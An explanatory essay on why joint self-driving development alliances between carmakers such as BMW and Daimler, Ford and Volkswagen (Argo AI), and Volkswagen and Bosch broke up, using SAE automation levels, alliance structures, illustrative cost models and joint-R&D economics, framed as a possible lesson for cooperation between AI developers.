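# Why Self-Driving Alliances Between Rival Companies Broke Up, and What That Suggests About Cooperation Between AI Developers

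## Self-driving alliances and how they are organised

Between 2016 and 2022, many companies working on automated driving agreed to do part of the work together. BMW and Daimler (then the owner of Mercedes-Benz), which compete for the same buyers, put engineers into shared teams. Ford and Volkswagen took equal stakes in Argo AI, a self-driving developer in Pittsburgh. In joint development alliances like these, companies build a technology together while still selling competing products. Nearly all have since ended, most within five years.

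### The levels of automation

The industry classifies automated driving on a scale from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels differ in whether the person or the machine drives, watches the road, and has to respond when the system cannot cope.

- Level 0, no driving automation. The person drives. A car with automatic emergency braking and nothing more is still at Level 0, because the brakes step in only for a moment.
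- Level 1, driver assistance. The system either steers or controls speed. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is SAE's own example.
- Level 2, partial driving automation. The system steers and controls speed together, but the driver must keep watching the road. BMW's Highway Assistant lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, while a camera checks that they are paying attention.
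- Level 3, conditional driving automation. The car drives itself in set conditions but can call the driver back. With BMW's Personal Pilot L3, on German motorways at up to 60 km/h, a driver could answer e-mails but had to take over on a signal. If the driver did not respond, the car brought itself to a stop.
- Level 4, high driving automation. The car needs no driver within a set area or use. The robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, are the example that Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, uses.
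- Level 5, full driving automation. The car would drive on any road in all conditions. Nobody has built one.

Both BMW examples come from BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*. They show why SAE assigns the level to the feature in use and not to the car. One car can offer Level 2 on one stretch of motorway and Level 3 on the next. SAE calls Level 1 "driver assistance", but carmakers mostly use the term for the Level 2 systems they sell in private cars, and it has that meaning here.

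### Why Level 2 and Level 4 are different businesses

Carmakers sell Level 2 systems as accessories to people who are already buying a car. The driver still does the hardest part of the job, which is noticing when the system is about to make a mistake, and BMW Group says the driver remains responsible at all times. The system can therefore be imperfect and still worth selling, and it can improve through software updates. BMW charges €1,450 for the Level 2 package on its iX3, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). That is a modest sum, but a large carmaker can collect it on many cars.

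A Level 4 robotaxi has no attentive driver to fall back on, so the developer earns next to nothing until the system is safe enough to drive alone. The customers are also different. When Volkswagen announced that it was joining Ford in Argo, the plan was a Level 4 system for ride sharing and goods delivery in dense urban areas, running in purpose-built vehicles. Such a business earns fares and delivery fees, but the operator has to pay for the fleet first. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, notes that no Level 4 vehicle is on sale to consumers. A robotaxi does have one advantage over a private car, because it only has to work inside its service area, while a car buyer expects the system to work wherever they drive.

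Level 3 lies between the two, and carmakers have found it hard to sell. BMW's system cost €6,000, needed an expensive lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) and worked only in slow motorway traffic. In February 2026 electrive reported that BMW would drop it with that spring's redesign of the 7 Series, and that Mercedes-Benz had paused its equivalent, Drive Pilot. A month later BMW's development chief, Joachim Post, said that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would return to it if it became commercially viable (S&P Global, 2026).

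Mercedes is now developing both driver assistance and driverless cars. It is fitting a "Level 2++" system (a marketing term, not an SAE level) to the S-Class it sells in the United States. WardsAuto reported that Mercedes has begun public road trials in Abu Dhabi of a driverless Level 4 robotaxi based on the same car. The two projects have different customers and will earn money on different timetables. Several alliances tried to cover both businesses under one agreement.

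### Three ways of working together

In a contractual alliance, the partners sign an agreement without creating a new company. BMW and Daimler chose this form. They signed a memorandum of understanding, which BMW Group (2019) announced on 28 February of that year, and then a contract, which BMW Group's *Contract signed* (2019) dates to 4 July. More than 1,200 specialists were to work on the project, often in mixed teams, at sites the two firms already ran near Munich and Stuttgart. Because there was no new company to hire them, the engineers stayed on the payroll of the firm that had sent them. In the release, BMW press officer Max-Morten Borgmann described the cooperation as non-exclusive, with the results open to other carmakers under licence. Each partner was to build the technology into its own cars independently.

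A company can leave a contractual alliance with little more than a decision. Neither partner had shares to sell when they put the work "temporarily on hold" on 19 June 2020 (BMW Group, *Partners reach joint decision*, 2020), and each went back to its own development path.

Volkswagen and Bosch, the German car-parts supplier, also formed a contractual alliance. Their Automated Driving Alliance began on 25 January 2022, when Volkswagen's software subsidiary, CARIAD, announced it in *Automated driving* (2022). Bosch's announcement, also titled *Automated driving*, describes mixed teams in Stuttgart, Ingolstadt and elsewhere, with more than 1,000 experts from the two companies at peak times. Bosch kept the right to offer the results to its other customers, who include Volkswagen's competitors. When the alliance ended on 1 July 2026, CARIAD (2026) announced that both sides retained access to the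 shared intellectual property and data, and that each would continue developing the software by itself. A contractual alliance can thus leave each partner with a full copy of what they made together.

A jointly owned developer is a separate company, with its own staff, that two or more partners own and fund. The best-known case is Argo, which Ford had backed since 2017. On 12 July 2019, Ford and Volkswagen announced that they would work with Argo together (Ford and Volkswagen, 2019). They were to hold equal stakes that together made up a substantial majority, with the rest set aside as an incentive pool for Argo's employees. Volkswagen contributed its own self-driving subsidiary, Autonomous Intelligent Driving, whose more than 200 staff joined Argo's 500. Ford and Volkswagen would each fit Argo's self-driving system to their own vehicles and continue to compete, as Ford's chief executive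 Jim Hackett stressed at the time. *The self-driving car race heats up* (Naughton and Rauwald, 2020) reports that the deal was complete by early June 2020, almost eleven months after the announcement. This suggests that a jointly owned developer takes longer to set up than a contract, as well as being harder to leave.

Partners can get out of a jointly owned company in several ways. They can close it, as Ford and Volkswagen did with Argo in October 2022. One owner can buy out the rest, as General Motors (GM) did in early 2025 at Cruise, the San Francisco robotaxi developer that it had controlled since 2016 and in which Honda had invested. An owner can also stop funding the company and let its share shrink while a partner's grows. Aptiv, a car-parts and software supplier, did this in 2024 at Motional, the robotaxi company it had owned equally with Hyundai.

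The owners can also divide the company between them. Volvo Cars and the Swedish safety supplier Autoliv signed the agreement to found Zenuity in January 2017. Each owned half, the company had its own board and premises, and both owners licensed their existing driver assistance technology to it. Volvo Cars (2017) announced the start of operations on 18 April. Autoliv later moved its electronics business, including its half of Zenuity, into a new company called Veoneer. In April 2020 the owners agreed to divide Zenuity by site and type of product. According to Volvo Cars, the Gothenburg and Shanghai operations went to a new Volvo company for unsupervised driving, and the German and American offices went to Veoneer for driver assistance. Under the plan that Veoneer (2020) filed with regulators, Zenuity would become a passive holding company for the intellectual property. It would keep the same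 two owners, and both would have full access to the intellectual property. Just Auto reported that the partners signed the definitive agreements on 1 July.

The third form is a supply deal, in which one company develops the system and the other buys it or provides something the developer needs, such as cars or passengers. The developer employs the engineers and keeps the technology, and the customer gets the right to use it. The customer can leave by no longer ordering, apart from anything the contract obliges it to buy. Volkswagen's partnership with Aurora, a Californian self-driving start-up, was close to this form. It began in January 2018, and Volkswagen confirmed in June 2019 that it was over.

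GM's alliance with the ride-hailing company Lyft also included a shareholding. In January 2016 GM invested $500 million in Lyft, and the two planned a network of driverless cars, with GM providing the vehicles and Lyft the riders. Neither company agreed to work only with the other, and in 2017 Lyft signed a partnership with Waymo.

A supply deal is not strictly joint development, since only one side builds the technology. It belongs in the comparison because carmakers ordinarily get technology they don't make themselves this way, so the other two forms have to improve on it. S&P Global described the Volkswagen–Bosch alliance as a major shift for both companies away from a supplier-customer relationship. Companies also combine the forms. Ford and Volkswagen had a contractual alliance for vans, pickups and electric cars, under a committee led by their chief executives, and kept it formally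 independent of their investment in Argo.

### Eight alliances

| Partners | Form | Start | End | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM, Lyft | Supply deal with a minority shareholding | January 2016 | No end announced; the network never opened | A network of on-demand driverless cars in the US |
| Volvo Cars, Autoliv (later Veoneer): Zenuity | Jointly owned developer, 50/50 | Agreement 3 January 2017; operations 18 April 2017 | Split announced 2 April 2020; definitive agreements 1 July 2020 | Driver assistance on sale by 2019, automated driving shortly after |
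| Volkswagen, Aurora | Supply deal | January 2018 | June 2019 | Aurora's self-driving system in Volkswagen Group vehicles |
| GM, Honda: Cruise | Jointly owned developer, GM in control | October 2018 (Honda joins) | December 2024 (GM stops funding robotaxis) | A purpose-built driverless vehicle for use worldwide |
| BMW, Daimler | Contractual alliance | Memorandum 28 February 2019; contract 4 July 2019 | On hold from 19 June 2020 | Systems up to Level 4 for motorways and parking, in private cars from 2024 |
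| Ford, Volkswagen: Argo AI | Jointly owned developer, equal stakes | Announced 12 July 2019; completed June 2020 | October 2022 (Argo closes) | A Level 4 system for ride sharing and deliveries in cities |
| Hyundai, Aptiv: Motional | Jointly owned developer, 50/50 | Announced September 2019; completed March 2020 | May 2024 (Hyundai takes control; Motional continues) | A driverless system for robotaxi operators and carmakers by 2022 |
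| Volkswagen (CARIAD), Bosch | Contractual alliance | 25 January 2022 | 1 July 2026 | Level 2 and Level 3 systems for all Volkswagen Group brands; Level 4 to be studied |

Only three of the eight alliances were between carmakers that compete directly: BMW with Daimler, Ford with Volkswagen, and GM with Honda. The other five paired a carmaker with a supplier, a software developer or a ride-hailing company, and those partners competed in fewer areas.

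The companies' own accounts of how their alliances ended should also be read with some care. BMW and Mercedes-Benz said they might resume their cooperation, but six years later they have not. Volkswagen and Bosch called theirs a success, and it did produce software that both will put into cars. But their 2022 plan included a Level 3 motorway system and a first installation in 2023. They finished with Level 2, and the car CARIAD gave as an example, the VW ID.EVERY1, goes into production in 2027.

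Even on a generous reading, these alliances were much shorter than the partners had promised. BMW and Daimler called their cooperation long-term when they signed the memorandum and again at the contract, then stopped two weeks before the contract's first anniversary, about four years before the first cars were due. Honda planned to fund Cruise for twelve years, but the arrangement lasted six. Why did companies that announced long commitments, and in some cases paid heavily to enter them, leave within a few years?

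Why the self-driving alliances broke up matters beyond the car industry because frontier AI developers, the companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in a somewhat similar position. They compete for the same customers, cooperate on some things, and have to make commitments before anyone knows what the technology will earn or when. If the alliances failed for reasons peculiar to cars, they are a poor guide to AI. But if they failed because of an expectation shift, meaning a change in the partners' beliefs about when the technology would work, what it would earn or what it would cost, then agreements between AI developers could be upset in the same way, perhaps more often, since expectations in AI change faster.

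## Why rival companies shared development

In early 2016 most large carmakers planned to develop self-driving cars alone, but by August 2017 several had changed course. *New alliances signal strategic shift in autonomous car race*, a Reuters story published by The Christian Science Monitor, reported that carmakers publicly cited a bigger pool of engineers as a reason to work together, while some privately feared that robotaxis would never earn enough to repay what the industry was spending on them. A board member at a German carmaker, speaking anonymously, said the market was substantial but might not justify the investment.

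Six of the eight alliances in the table above began after that story. The partners already knew that the profits were doubtful, and for some of them the doubt was a reason to join. Discovering that robotaxis were a risky business therefore does not adequately explain why they later left.

### Cost, doubtful profit and scarce engineers

Most of the cost of a self-driving system is fixed. Engineers, test cars and data centres cost about the same whether the system ends up in ten thousand vehicles or ten million, so a smaller carmaker pays more per car. In 2018, Volkswagen delivered 10.8 million vehicles, Daimler 3.4 million and BMW about 2.5 million. If, for illustration, a system cost €1 billion a year and every vehicle carried an equal share, that would come to about €90 per vehicle at Volkswagen, €400 at BMW, and €170 at BMW and Daimler combined. Rauwald and Sachgau (2019) pointed out in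 *Daimler and BMW to Co-Develop Next Generation of Self-Drive Cars* that BMW and Mercedes-Benz earned higher margins than mass-market brands but found economies of scale harder to reach.

Reuters reported that Ford and GM each planned to spend $2 billion or more on urban self-driving fleets. When Volkswagen joined Argo, it committed $1 billion in cash and a subsidiary valued at $1.6 billion, and it agreed to buy $500 million of Argo shares from Ford over three years, according to Ford (2019). Volkswagen's payment for the shares would cover most of the $600 million that Ford still owed Argo from the $1 billion it had promised in 2017.

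Companies were also spending much of this money on the same problems. BMW's managers had toured start-ups and suppliers to see how BMW compared. Klaus Büttner, who ran its autonomous driving projects, told Reuters that many companies were "swimming in the same sludge". BMW responded by teaming up with the chipmaker Intel and the camera specialist Mobileye. BMW Group (2016) announced that the three would build a common platform and offer it to other carmakers.

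Estimates of what a working system would earn varied widely. McKinsey thought that car sharing and ride-hailing, worth $53 billion in 2016, could be worth $2 trillion by 2030. Frost & Sullivan expected self-driving vehicles to make up only 10 to 15 per cent of vehicles in Europe by then. Insurance Journal's *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019* (2017) reports that GM's president, Dan Ammann, told investors one self-driving car could eventually bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its life, compared with the $30,000 or so that GM collected on an ordinary car.

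BMW's development chief, Klaus Fröhlich, expected to lose money on the first fully autonomous cars but wanted to build them anyway, because he thought a carmaker without the technology would become irrelevant. He was glad to share the burden. Part of the worry was that technology companies would come between carmakers and their customers. In 2015 BMW, Daimler and Audi had bought the mapping company HERE for €2.5 billion to depend less on Google. The analyst Sam Abuelsamid told Automotive News Europe in 2018 that people who summon a car on demand care little about its brand, which would make it hard for many carmakers to stand out.

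Engineers who could do the work were scarce, and alliances offered ways to get them. Ford announced in August 2016 that it would double its Silicon Valley team (release reprinted in Electrek, 2016). Six months later it took a majority stake in Argo, whose founders had led self-driving teams at Google and Uber, and promised Argo's employees a significant share of the equity (Ford, 2017). Mark Fields, then Ford's chief executive, said that a separate company could recruit with competitive pay and equity, according to International Business Times' *Ford is investing $1 billion in self-driving tech startup Argo AI*. Hyundai got its engineers by paying for half of a new company, with $1.6 billion in cash and $0.4 billion in services and access to research. Its partner, Aptiv, supplied the technology and about 700 employees (Aptiv, 2019).

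Honda, by contrast, backed Cruise to buy into a programme already under way, and offered its skill in designing roomy vehicles in return. Its $2 billion of project funding was spread over twelve years, an average of about $170 million a year, on top of a $750 million equity investment (General Motors, 2018).

The companies also limited what they would share. While Ford was negotiating with Volkswagen, Hackett called the relationship a "delicate dance" and wanted to move cautiously on electric cars. Jacques Aschenbroich, head of the French parts supplier Valeo, wanted no partners in sensors and the first layer of software.

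### What the companies forecast when they signed

The carmakers put dates on many of their plans, and these give a rough idea of what they expected the money to buy.

| Date | Companies | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2016 | BMW, Intel, Mobileye | Highly and fully automated driving in series production by 2021, opening the way to self-driving fleets in cities | BMW Group |
| 16 August 2016 | Ford | A high-volume Level 4 vehicle for ride sharing in 2021 | Electrek |
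| 10 February 2017 | Ford, Argo | The same vehicle, still in 2021 | Ford |
| 4 April 2017 | Daimler, Bosch | Driverless vehicles on city streets by the start of the 2020s | Bosch |
| 30 November 2017 | GM | Robotaxi fleets in several dense cities in 2019 | Insurance Journal |
| 3 October 2018 | GM, Honda, Cruise | No launch date | General Motors |
| 28 February 2019 | BMW, Daimler | Technology ready for the market by the mid-2020s; the July contract specified 2024 | BMW Group |
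| 12 July 2019 | Ford, Volkswagen, Argo | No launch date for Argo's system | Ford |
| 23 September 2019 | Hyundai, Aptiv | Fully driverless tests in 2020; a production-ready system in 2022 | Aptiv |

In both 2016 and 2019, BMW's launch date was five years away. In 2016 it spoke of driverless city fleets based on a model called the iNEXT, but by February 2019 its plans were more modest. It expected the iNEXT to arrive in 2021 at Level 3, with Level 4 only in pilot projects, and its new work with Daimler was on motorway driving and parking. Ford kept its 2021 date when it invested in Argo but later pushed it back. Honda invested in another carmaker's self-driving developer in 2018, and Volkswagen did the same in 2019. Neither deal came with a launch date, perhaps because the earlier dates already looked doubtful.

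The funding terms are better evidence of what executives privately believed than the press releases, which companies issue partly to impress investors. Several of the releases carried the usual legal warning that results could differ materially. Ford's $1 billion for Argo was to last five years from early 2017, so the vehicle was due on the road before the money ran out. Honda's funding was to last twelve years, which left far more room for delay.

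### When joint development beats the alternatives

A company thinking of joining an alliance has to compare it with its outside option, the best it could do otherwise: build alone, buy from a supplier, or stop. The following example shows how that comparison works. **The numbers are invented to show the logic and are not estimates of any real company's figures.**

Let V be the market value, in billions, of a working system to the only company that has it. Assume that development succeeds half the time and that stopping is worth zero.

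Building alone costs 4, so the expected gain is 0.5V − 4. If two companies build together, each pays 2 plus 20 per cent for integration (the money and time needed to merge two existing technologies or teams), or 2.4 in total. Each then keeps only 80 per cent of V, because its rival sells the same system, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.8V − 2.4, or 0.4V − 2.4.

Joint development beats stopping when 0.4V is more than 2.4, which means V is above 6. It beats building alone when 0.4V − 2.4 is more than 0.5V − 4, which means V is below 16. The participation range, the expected market values at which a partner does best by developing jointly, is therefore 6 to 16. Below 6, both partners stop. Above 16, each prefers to build alone, because sharing saves a fixed 1.6 in costs, while the loss from a rival having the same system grows with the market.

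Now suppose a supplier offers a system with the same chance of working. The customer pays a fee of 0.5 in advance and keeps 60 per cent of V, so buying yields 0.3V − 0.5.

| V | Build alone | Build jointly | Buy | Best without the supplier | Best with the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.0 | −0.8 | 0.7 | Stop | Buy |
| 7 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | Build jointly | Buy |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.1 | Build jointly | Buy |
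| 16 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.3 | Alone or jointly | Buy |
| 20 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 | Build alone | Build alone |

Joint work is now never the best choice, because it beats buying only when V is above 19, and at those values building alone beats both. An alliance can thus lose its purpose when another company starts selling a good enough system, even if neither partner has changed its mind about the market.

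Without the supplier, the alliance can end if the partners' expectations shift in either direction. Two partners who expect V to be 12 will work together, but they will stop if they come to expect 5, and separate and compete if they come to expect 20. They also have to roughly agree on what V will be, since an alliance needs both of them. Even in the range where they would work together, the advantage is small. It is greatest at V = 8, where joint work is worth 0.8 and building alone is worth nothing, and a modest disagreement over who pays for what could eliminate it.

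The results depend heavily on the assumptions, and some changes help the alliance a great deal.

| Change to the example | V at which joint work is best, no supplier | With the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 to 16 | Never |
| Integration cost is 50% | 7.5 to 10 | Never |
| Integration cost is 60% | Never | Never |
| The rival, if left alone, would build its own system | 6 to 32 | 19 to 32 |
| Joint work succeeds 60% of the time | 5 to 80 | About 10.6 to 80 |

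The fourth row assumes that the rival also has a 50 per cent chance, and that its success would cost a company building alone the same fifth of V. This makes going alone less attractive, since a company that leaves the alliance may face a competitor with a working system anyway. The last row matters most. If pooling scarce engineers raises the chance of success even from 50 to 60 per cent, joint work is the best choice over a very wide range, with or without a supplier. Carmakers stressed this benefit in public, and the argument for alliances depends on it more than on cost sharing. But a merged team that spends its time reconciling two designs could have a lower chance of success than either team had before.

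The range also shifts as the work progresses, because money already spent no longer affects the decision. Suppose the partners are halfway through, and each would keep a copy of the joint work if they parted. Finishing jointly now costs each partner 1.2 and finishing alone costs 2, so joint work is best only for V between 3 and 8. A partner that expected V to be 12 all along would have joined at the start but would now prefer to leave. This probably overstates the temptation to leave, since two systems finished separately from the same code might still be much alike. Still, it suggests that partners with a strong market ahead of them have less reason to stay together as they near the finish, and that it is worth agreeing at the start on terms that make leaving expensive.

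### Joint ventures as options

In the example, each company decides once, on its best guess. Companies that are unsure about a market may prefer to pay a little now and decide later, and economists call the right to decide later a real option. *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire* (Kogut, 1991) applied the idea to jointly owned companies. A firm takes a share in a venture to enter an uncertain market. If the market grows, the firm buys out its partner and expands, and if the market doesn't grow, the firm has risked only its share. On this view, a venture that ends in a buyout has often succeeded.

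Bruce Kogut, a management scholar, tested this on 92 manufacturing joint ventures. An acquisition became more likely when the market for a venture's product grew unexpectedly, but the venture was no more likely to be dissolved when shipments fell unexpectedly short. He took this as strong support for the options view, since the holder of an option can exercise it when conditions improve and wait when they worsen. In *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly*, an article for managers in Chief Executive, he added that partners who did other business together were less likely to dissolve a venture, because a break-up could damage those dealings.

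Honda's stake in Cruise, with its payments spread over twelve years, looks much like such an option. But the second half of Kogut's result may not apply to driverless cars. The ventures he studied sold products, so an owner disappointed by sales could often keep the business going on what it earned. A robotaxi developer has no such income, so its owners must keep paying to hold the option open. Bad news then gives them a reason to stop, much as a fall in V below 6 does in the example.

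*What makes and what does not make a real option* (2009) raises another difficulty. It argues that uncertainty should affect the size of a foreign investor's stake as the theory predicts only if it resolves itself outside the venture, not if the partners resolve it through their own actions. Carmakers faced both kinds. A company with a small stake could wait to see what regulators would allow or whether Waymo's service would attract riders, but it had to pay for the engineering to find out whether its own system worked.

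### Cooperative research between competitors

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, asked how much research two competitors will do if they plan it together and then compete for customers. This is close to what BMW and Daimler agreed, since each was to sell the results in its own cars.

In their model, two firms sell the same product, and the price falls as their combined output rises. Each firm first decides how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers a firm's unit cost, and some of the benefit leaks to its rival without payment. The first firm's unit cost is A − x₁ − βx₂, where A is the starting cost per unit, x₁ and x₂ are the two firms' amounts of research, and β is the share that leaks. Research becomes steadily more expensive as a firm does more of it.

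When β, the share of each firm's research that leaks to its rival, is above 0.5, firms that plan their research together do more of it and produce more than firms that plan separately. When β is below 0.5, they do less of both. This is because firms that maximise their joint profit consider how each firm's research affects the other, which separate firms ignore. If little leaks, one firm's research mainly gives it a cost advantage that takes sales from the other, so firms planning together cut back. If a lot leaks, one firm's research lets the other produce more too, so they do more research.

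Suppose two rival firms sell the same product. The highest price any buyer would pay is 10 above the starting unit cost, and the price falls by 1 for each extra unit sold. Doing x units of research costs a firm x² and lowers its own unit cost by x and its rival's by βx. When β is 0.8, each firm does about 1.8 units of research if the two plan their research separately and about 3.1 if they plan it jointly. When β is 0.2, each does about 2.6 units separately and 1.6 jointly.

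In a correction to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* published two years later, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) fixed an error in their ranking for small spillovers and discussed what determines β. General research leaks more than applied development, and firms can raise β by how they organise the work. Partners who run integrated laboratories and communicate perfectly would have a β of 1. The carmakers guarded their software closely when working alone but put engineers into mixed teams once they were allied, so the fair comparison is between separate research with a low β and joint research with a high one. In the numerical case, research rises from 2.6 at a β of 0.2 to 4 when the partners share everything.

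Under the model's assumptions, competitors have a good reason to cooperate and no reason to stop. In the model, research always works, merging two teams costs nothing, and no third firm sells a substitute. Cooperating firms can never do worse than separate ones, because they could always agree to do the amounts of research they would have chosen separately. The economists called their analysis very partial.

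They also assumed that a firm does all its research either jointly or separately. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* instead models firms that do both at once. In the model, each kind of research makes the other more productive, and joint research makes up between 20 and 80 per cent of the total when two firms compete. Daimler worked similarly in 2019. While joining forces with BMW on motorway driving, it was also preparing a robotaxi pilot with Bosch in San José and developing its own Level 3 cars. BMW Group confirmed that both partners' existing projects would continue unchanged, and BMW kept its platform with Intel and Mobileye. Each partner therefore entered the alliance with a programme of its own that it could return to.

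## BMW and Daimler: merging two engineering programmes

BMW and Daimler had a mixed record of working together before 2019. Around 2010 they discussed buying parts and building engines and gearboxes together. According to Schmitt's *The Marriage That Never Was*, the joint purchasing achieved little and the engine and gearbox projects went nowhere, although both companies denied a Der Spiegel report that they had stopped talking. A more serious dispute followed in July 2017. Daimler had told the competition authorities about an alleged cartel of German carmakers that included both companies. BMW then suspended talks with Daimler about new joint projects, according to Reuters' *BMW halts project talks after Daimler blew whistle* (2017), citing the Süddeutsche Zeitung. An industry source told the newspaper that the disclosure had "totally damaged" BMW's trust in Daimler.

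Nineteen months later the two companies signed their memorandum on automated driving. They already co-owned the mapping company HERE, and they had just merged their car-sharing and ride-hailing services. Those businesses had little effect on how a BMW or a Mercedes drives, whereas a self-driving system goes into the car, and each company had been building its own for years.

### What the partners planned

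Bloomberg first reported the plan in December 2018, according to Fortune (2019). When the companies confirmed it, they mostly promised faster progress. Fröhlich, BMW's development chief, expected their combined expertise to "speed up the spread of this technology", and BMW Group listed shorter innovation cycles among the goals. Ola Källenius, who then ran Daimler's research and development, wanted a reliable overall system instead of "individual, stand-alone solutions".

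Under the contract of 4 July 2019, the joint teams were to set up a shared data centre, write the driving functions and software, and design a scalable architecture for driver assistance, including its sensors. Such an architecture is one basic design that covers several levels of automation. A cheaper car might have a few cameras, a radar and a small computer, and an expensive one might have more sensors and a faster computer, but both would run much of the same software. This would spread the development cost over many more cars.

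The 1,200 or more specialists were to work at BMW's self-driving campus in Unterschleissheim, the Mercedes-Benz technology centre in Sindelfingen and Daimler's test centre in Immendingen. The partners may never have intended to merge the two groups fully. Borgmann wrote in the English release that the specialists would work "often in mixed teams", but the German version, BMW Group's *Vertragsunterzeichnung erfolgt* (2019), has "zum Teil auch in gemischten Teams" ("partly also in mixed teams").

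Other carmakers could join the alliance. Seven weeks after the contract, *Audi to join Mercedes, BMW development alliance* (Taylor, 2019) cited a report in the German weekly WirtschaftsWoche that Audi was about to join and would announce it at the Frankfurt motor show in September. When BMW and Mercedes-Benz announced ten months later that they were putting the alliance on hold, they mentioned Audi only as a fellow buyer of HERE.

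It is uncertain how much joint engineering the companies did in between. The June 2020 announcement does not mention a prototype, a test car or a working data centre. Hammerschmidt, in *BMW, Daimler put joint auto-driving R&D on hold*, wrote that the companies had ended their joint activities before they had really begun. The partners probably spent most of the 50 weeks comparing plans. If so, 1,200 was the number of people they meant to assign, and far fewer may have worked together.

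### What each company kept

Both companies continued their own projects alongside the joint one. A BMW spokesman told Hammerschmidt that these separate projects were for the first generation of automated vehicles, while the cooperation was for the longer term. BMW's partners on the iNEXT system now included Fiat Chrysler as well as Intel and Mobileye, and BMW was testing its technology in more than 70 cars around the world. Daimler had written most of its safety software in-house from the start, and it was working with Bosch on a city project meant to reach Levels 4 and 5.

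BMW and Daimler sensibly kept their existing programmes as insurance, and both had cars to launch before 2024. But keeping the old programmes made the alliance harder to sustain, because the engineers who best understood the existing systems were also the most useful for designing the next one. Any time they spent on the joint architecture slowed the products their own company was about to sell.

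It also gave each partner a cheaper way to build alone. In the invented example in the previous section, a system cost a company 4 to build alone and 2.4 to build with a partner. Suppose a company could reuse its existing platform for 40 per cent of the next one, while a joint platform had to be built from scratch. Building alone would then also cost 2.4, and the company would not have to share the result with a rival, so joint work would never be the better choice, however large the market.

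Fröhlich described something close to this when the alliance stopped, saying that BMW's current technology had "very strong, sustainable potential" and could give customers what they needed for many years. He had an obvious reason to praise BMW's technology, but his claim is consistent with the company's decision to return to it.

### Why two working systems are expensive to merge

Two companies with working self-driving systems would find it difficult to combine the better parts of each, because the parts depend on one another. For example, when a lorry brakes in front of a self-driving car on a motorway, several parts of the car's system have to work together to respond.

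The car first has to detect the lorry. It feeds measurements from cameras, radars and sometimes a lidar to software that has learned to recognise vehicles from many hours of recordings, made with particular sensors in particular positions. If engineers move a camera or replace it with one of a different resolution, the software may recognise lorries less reliably, and they have to retrain it or at least test it again. If two partners use different sensors, adopting one company's set makes much of the other's data less useful, and choosing a new set does the same to both companies' data. A shared data centre is most useful once both fleets record with the same equipment.

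Next, a computer has to process the measurements within a fraction of a second, using little enough power that the car can supply it and keep the computer cool. Engineers achieve this by fitting the software closely to the chip, so moving it to another chip means rewriting and retesting the parts that depend on the old one. For BMW, choosing a chip also meant choosing a partner, because Intel and Mobileye had helped build its platform.

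The recognition software then passes a description of the lorry to the planning software, which decides whether to brake. The agreed form of that description is called an interface. One team might measure the distance from the front bumper and another from the rear axle, but that difference takes minutes to fix. Undocumented quirks cause more trouble. If a company's recognition software tends to detect braking lorries slightly late, its engineers may have tuned the planner to brake hard as soon as a warning arrives. If that planner is then connected to the other company's quicker recognition software, it will brake too hard, even though each program works well on its own.

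The partners also have to make a safety case for the combined system, which is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. BMW and Daimler already agreed on the general method and had published a white paper on it with nine other companies two days before they signed the contract. Engineers using that method start with the overall goal of being safer than the average driver and derive a safety objective for each component from it. A change to one component can therefore undermine the evidence for everything that relies on it. The two companies may also disagree about how much evidence is enough, and neither can simply accept the other's judgement, because each is responsible for the cars it sells.

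Finally, a common system needs common parts, but each company has its own contracts for sensors and chips, often agreed years before a car goes on sale. The partners must also find out what each supplier will have ready and when. If the chip they want will arrive too late for a 2024 car, they have to change the architecture or the launch date.

Each company in an alliance still has to adapt the shared technology to its own cars, which have different brakes, steering and wiring. BMW and Daimler had agreed to do this separately, so the alliance could not save them money on it.

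Unlike ordinary development costs, these fall mostly at the start, when the partners are choosing the sensors, the chip and the interfaces. The savings come later, when one team can maintain what two teams maintained before. Spokespeople for both companies told Hammerschmidt that the friction came from merging two technology paths into one. "We have found that harmonizing two development departments costs speed," said a Daimler spokeswoman. The partners had promised speed in February 2019. Neither company's announcements give a figure for the integration cost, so her remark is the most direct evidence of it.

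### Why the partners stopped

In their announcement of 19 June 2020, the companies said their experts could not hold detailed discussions, or talk to suppliers about technology roadmaps, until the contract was signed. After those talks, BMW Group wrote, both sides decided the timing was wrong because of the cost of a common platform and business and economic conditions.

Business had worsened even before the pandemic closed factories and showrooms in the spring of 2020. BMW's pre-tax profit fell from €9.8 billion in 2018 to €7.1 billion in 2019, although its revenue rose from €97.5 billion to €104.2 billion. Roughly half of the fall in profit came not from trading but from a provision of about €1.4 billion in BMW's 2019 accounts for the EU competition case that followed Daimler's disclosure.

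Lower profits can explain why a company would leave an alliance if the joint work costs more at first. Otherwise, a shortage of money would make sharing the bill more attractive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building alone costs €1 billion a year for five years. Building together costs each partner €1.5 billion in each of the first two years, while the teams merge, and €0.4 billion in each of the next three. The alliance saves each partner €0.8 billion overall but costs it an extra €1 billion in the first two years. A company that suddenly has to protect its cash might well give up the later saving. On this reading, the expense of the platform and the state of the economy were parts of the same reason.

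The remark about expert discussions is more revealing, because it implies that senior managers had announced a 2024 launch and a team of 1,200 before the people who would do the work had compared their plans in detail. The explanation is convenient for both managements, since it spares them the blame for misjudging the cost, but it is plausible. Signing may still have been reasonable. A contractual alliance costs little to leave, so it let the companies look at each other's plans at modest expense. Their mistake was to describe this arrangement as a long-term strategic cooperation.

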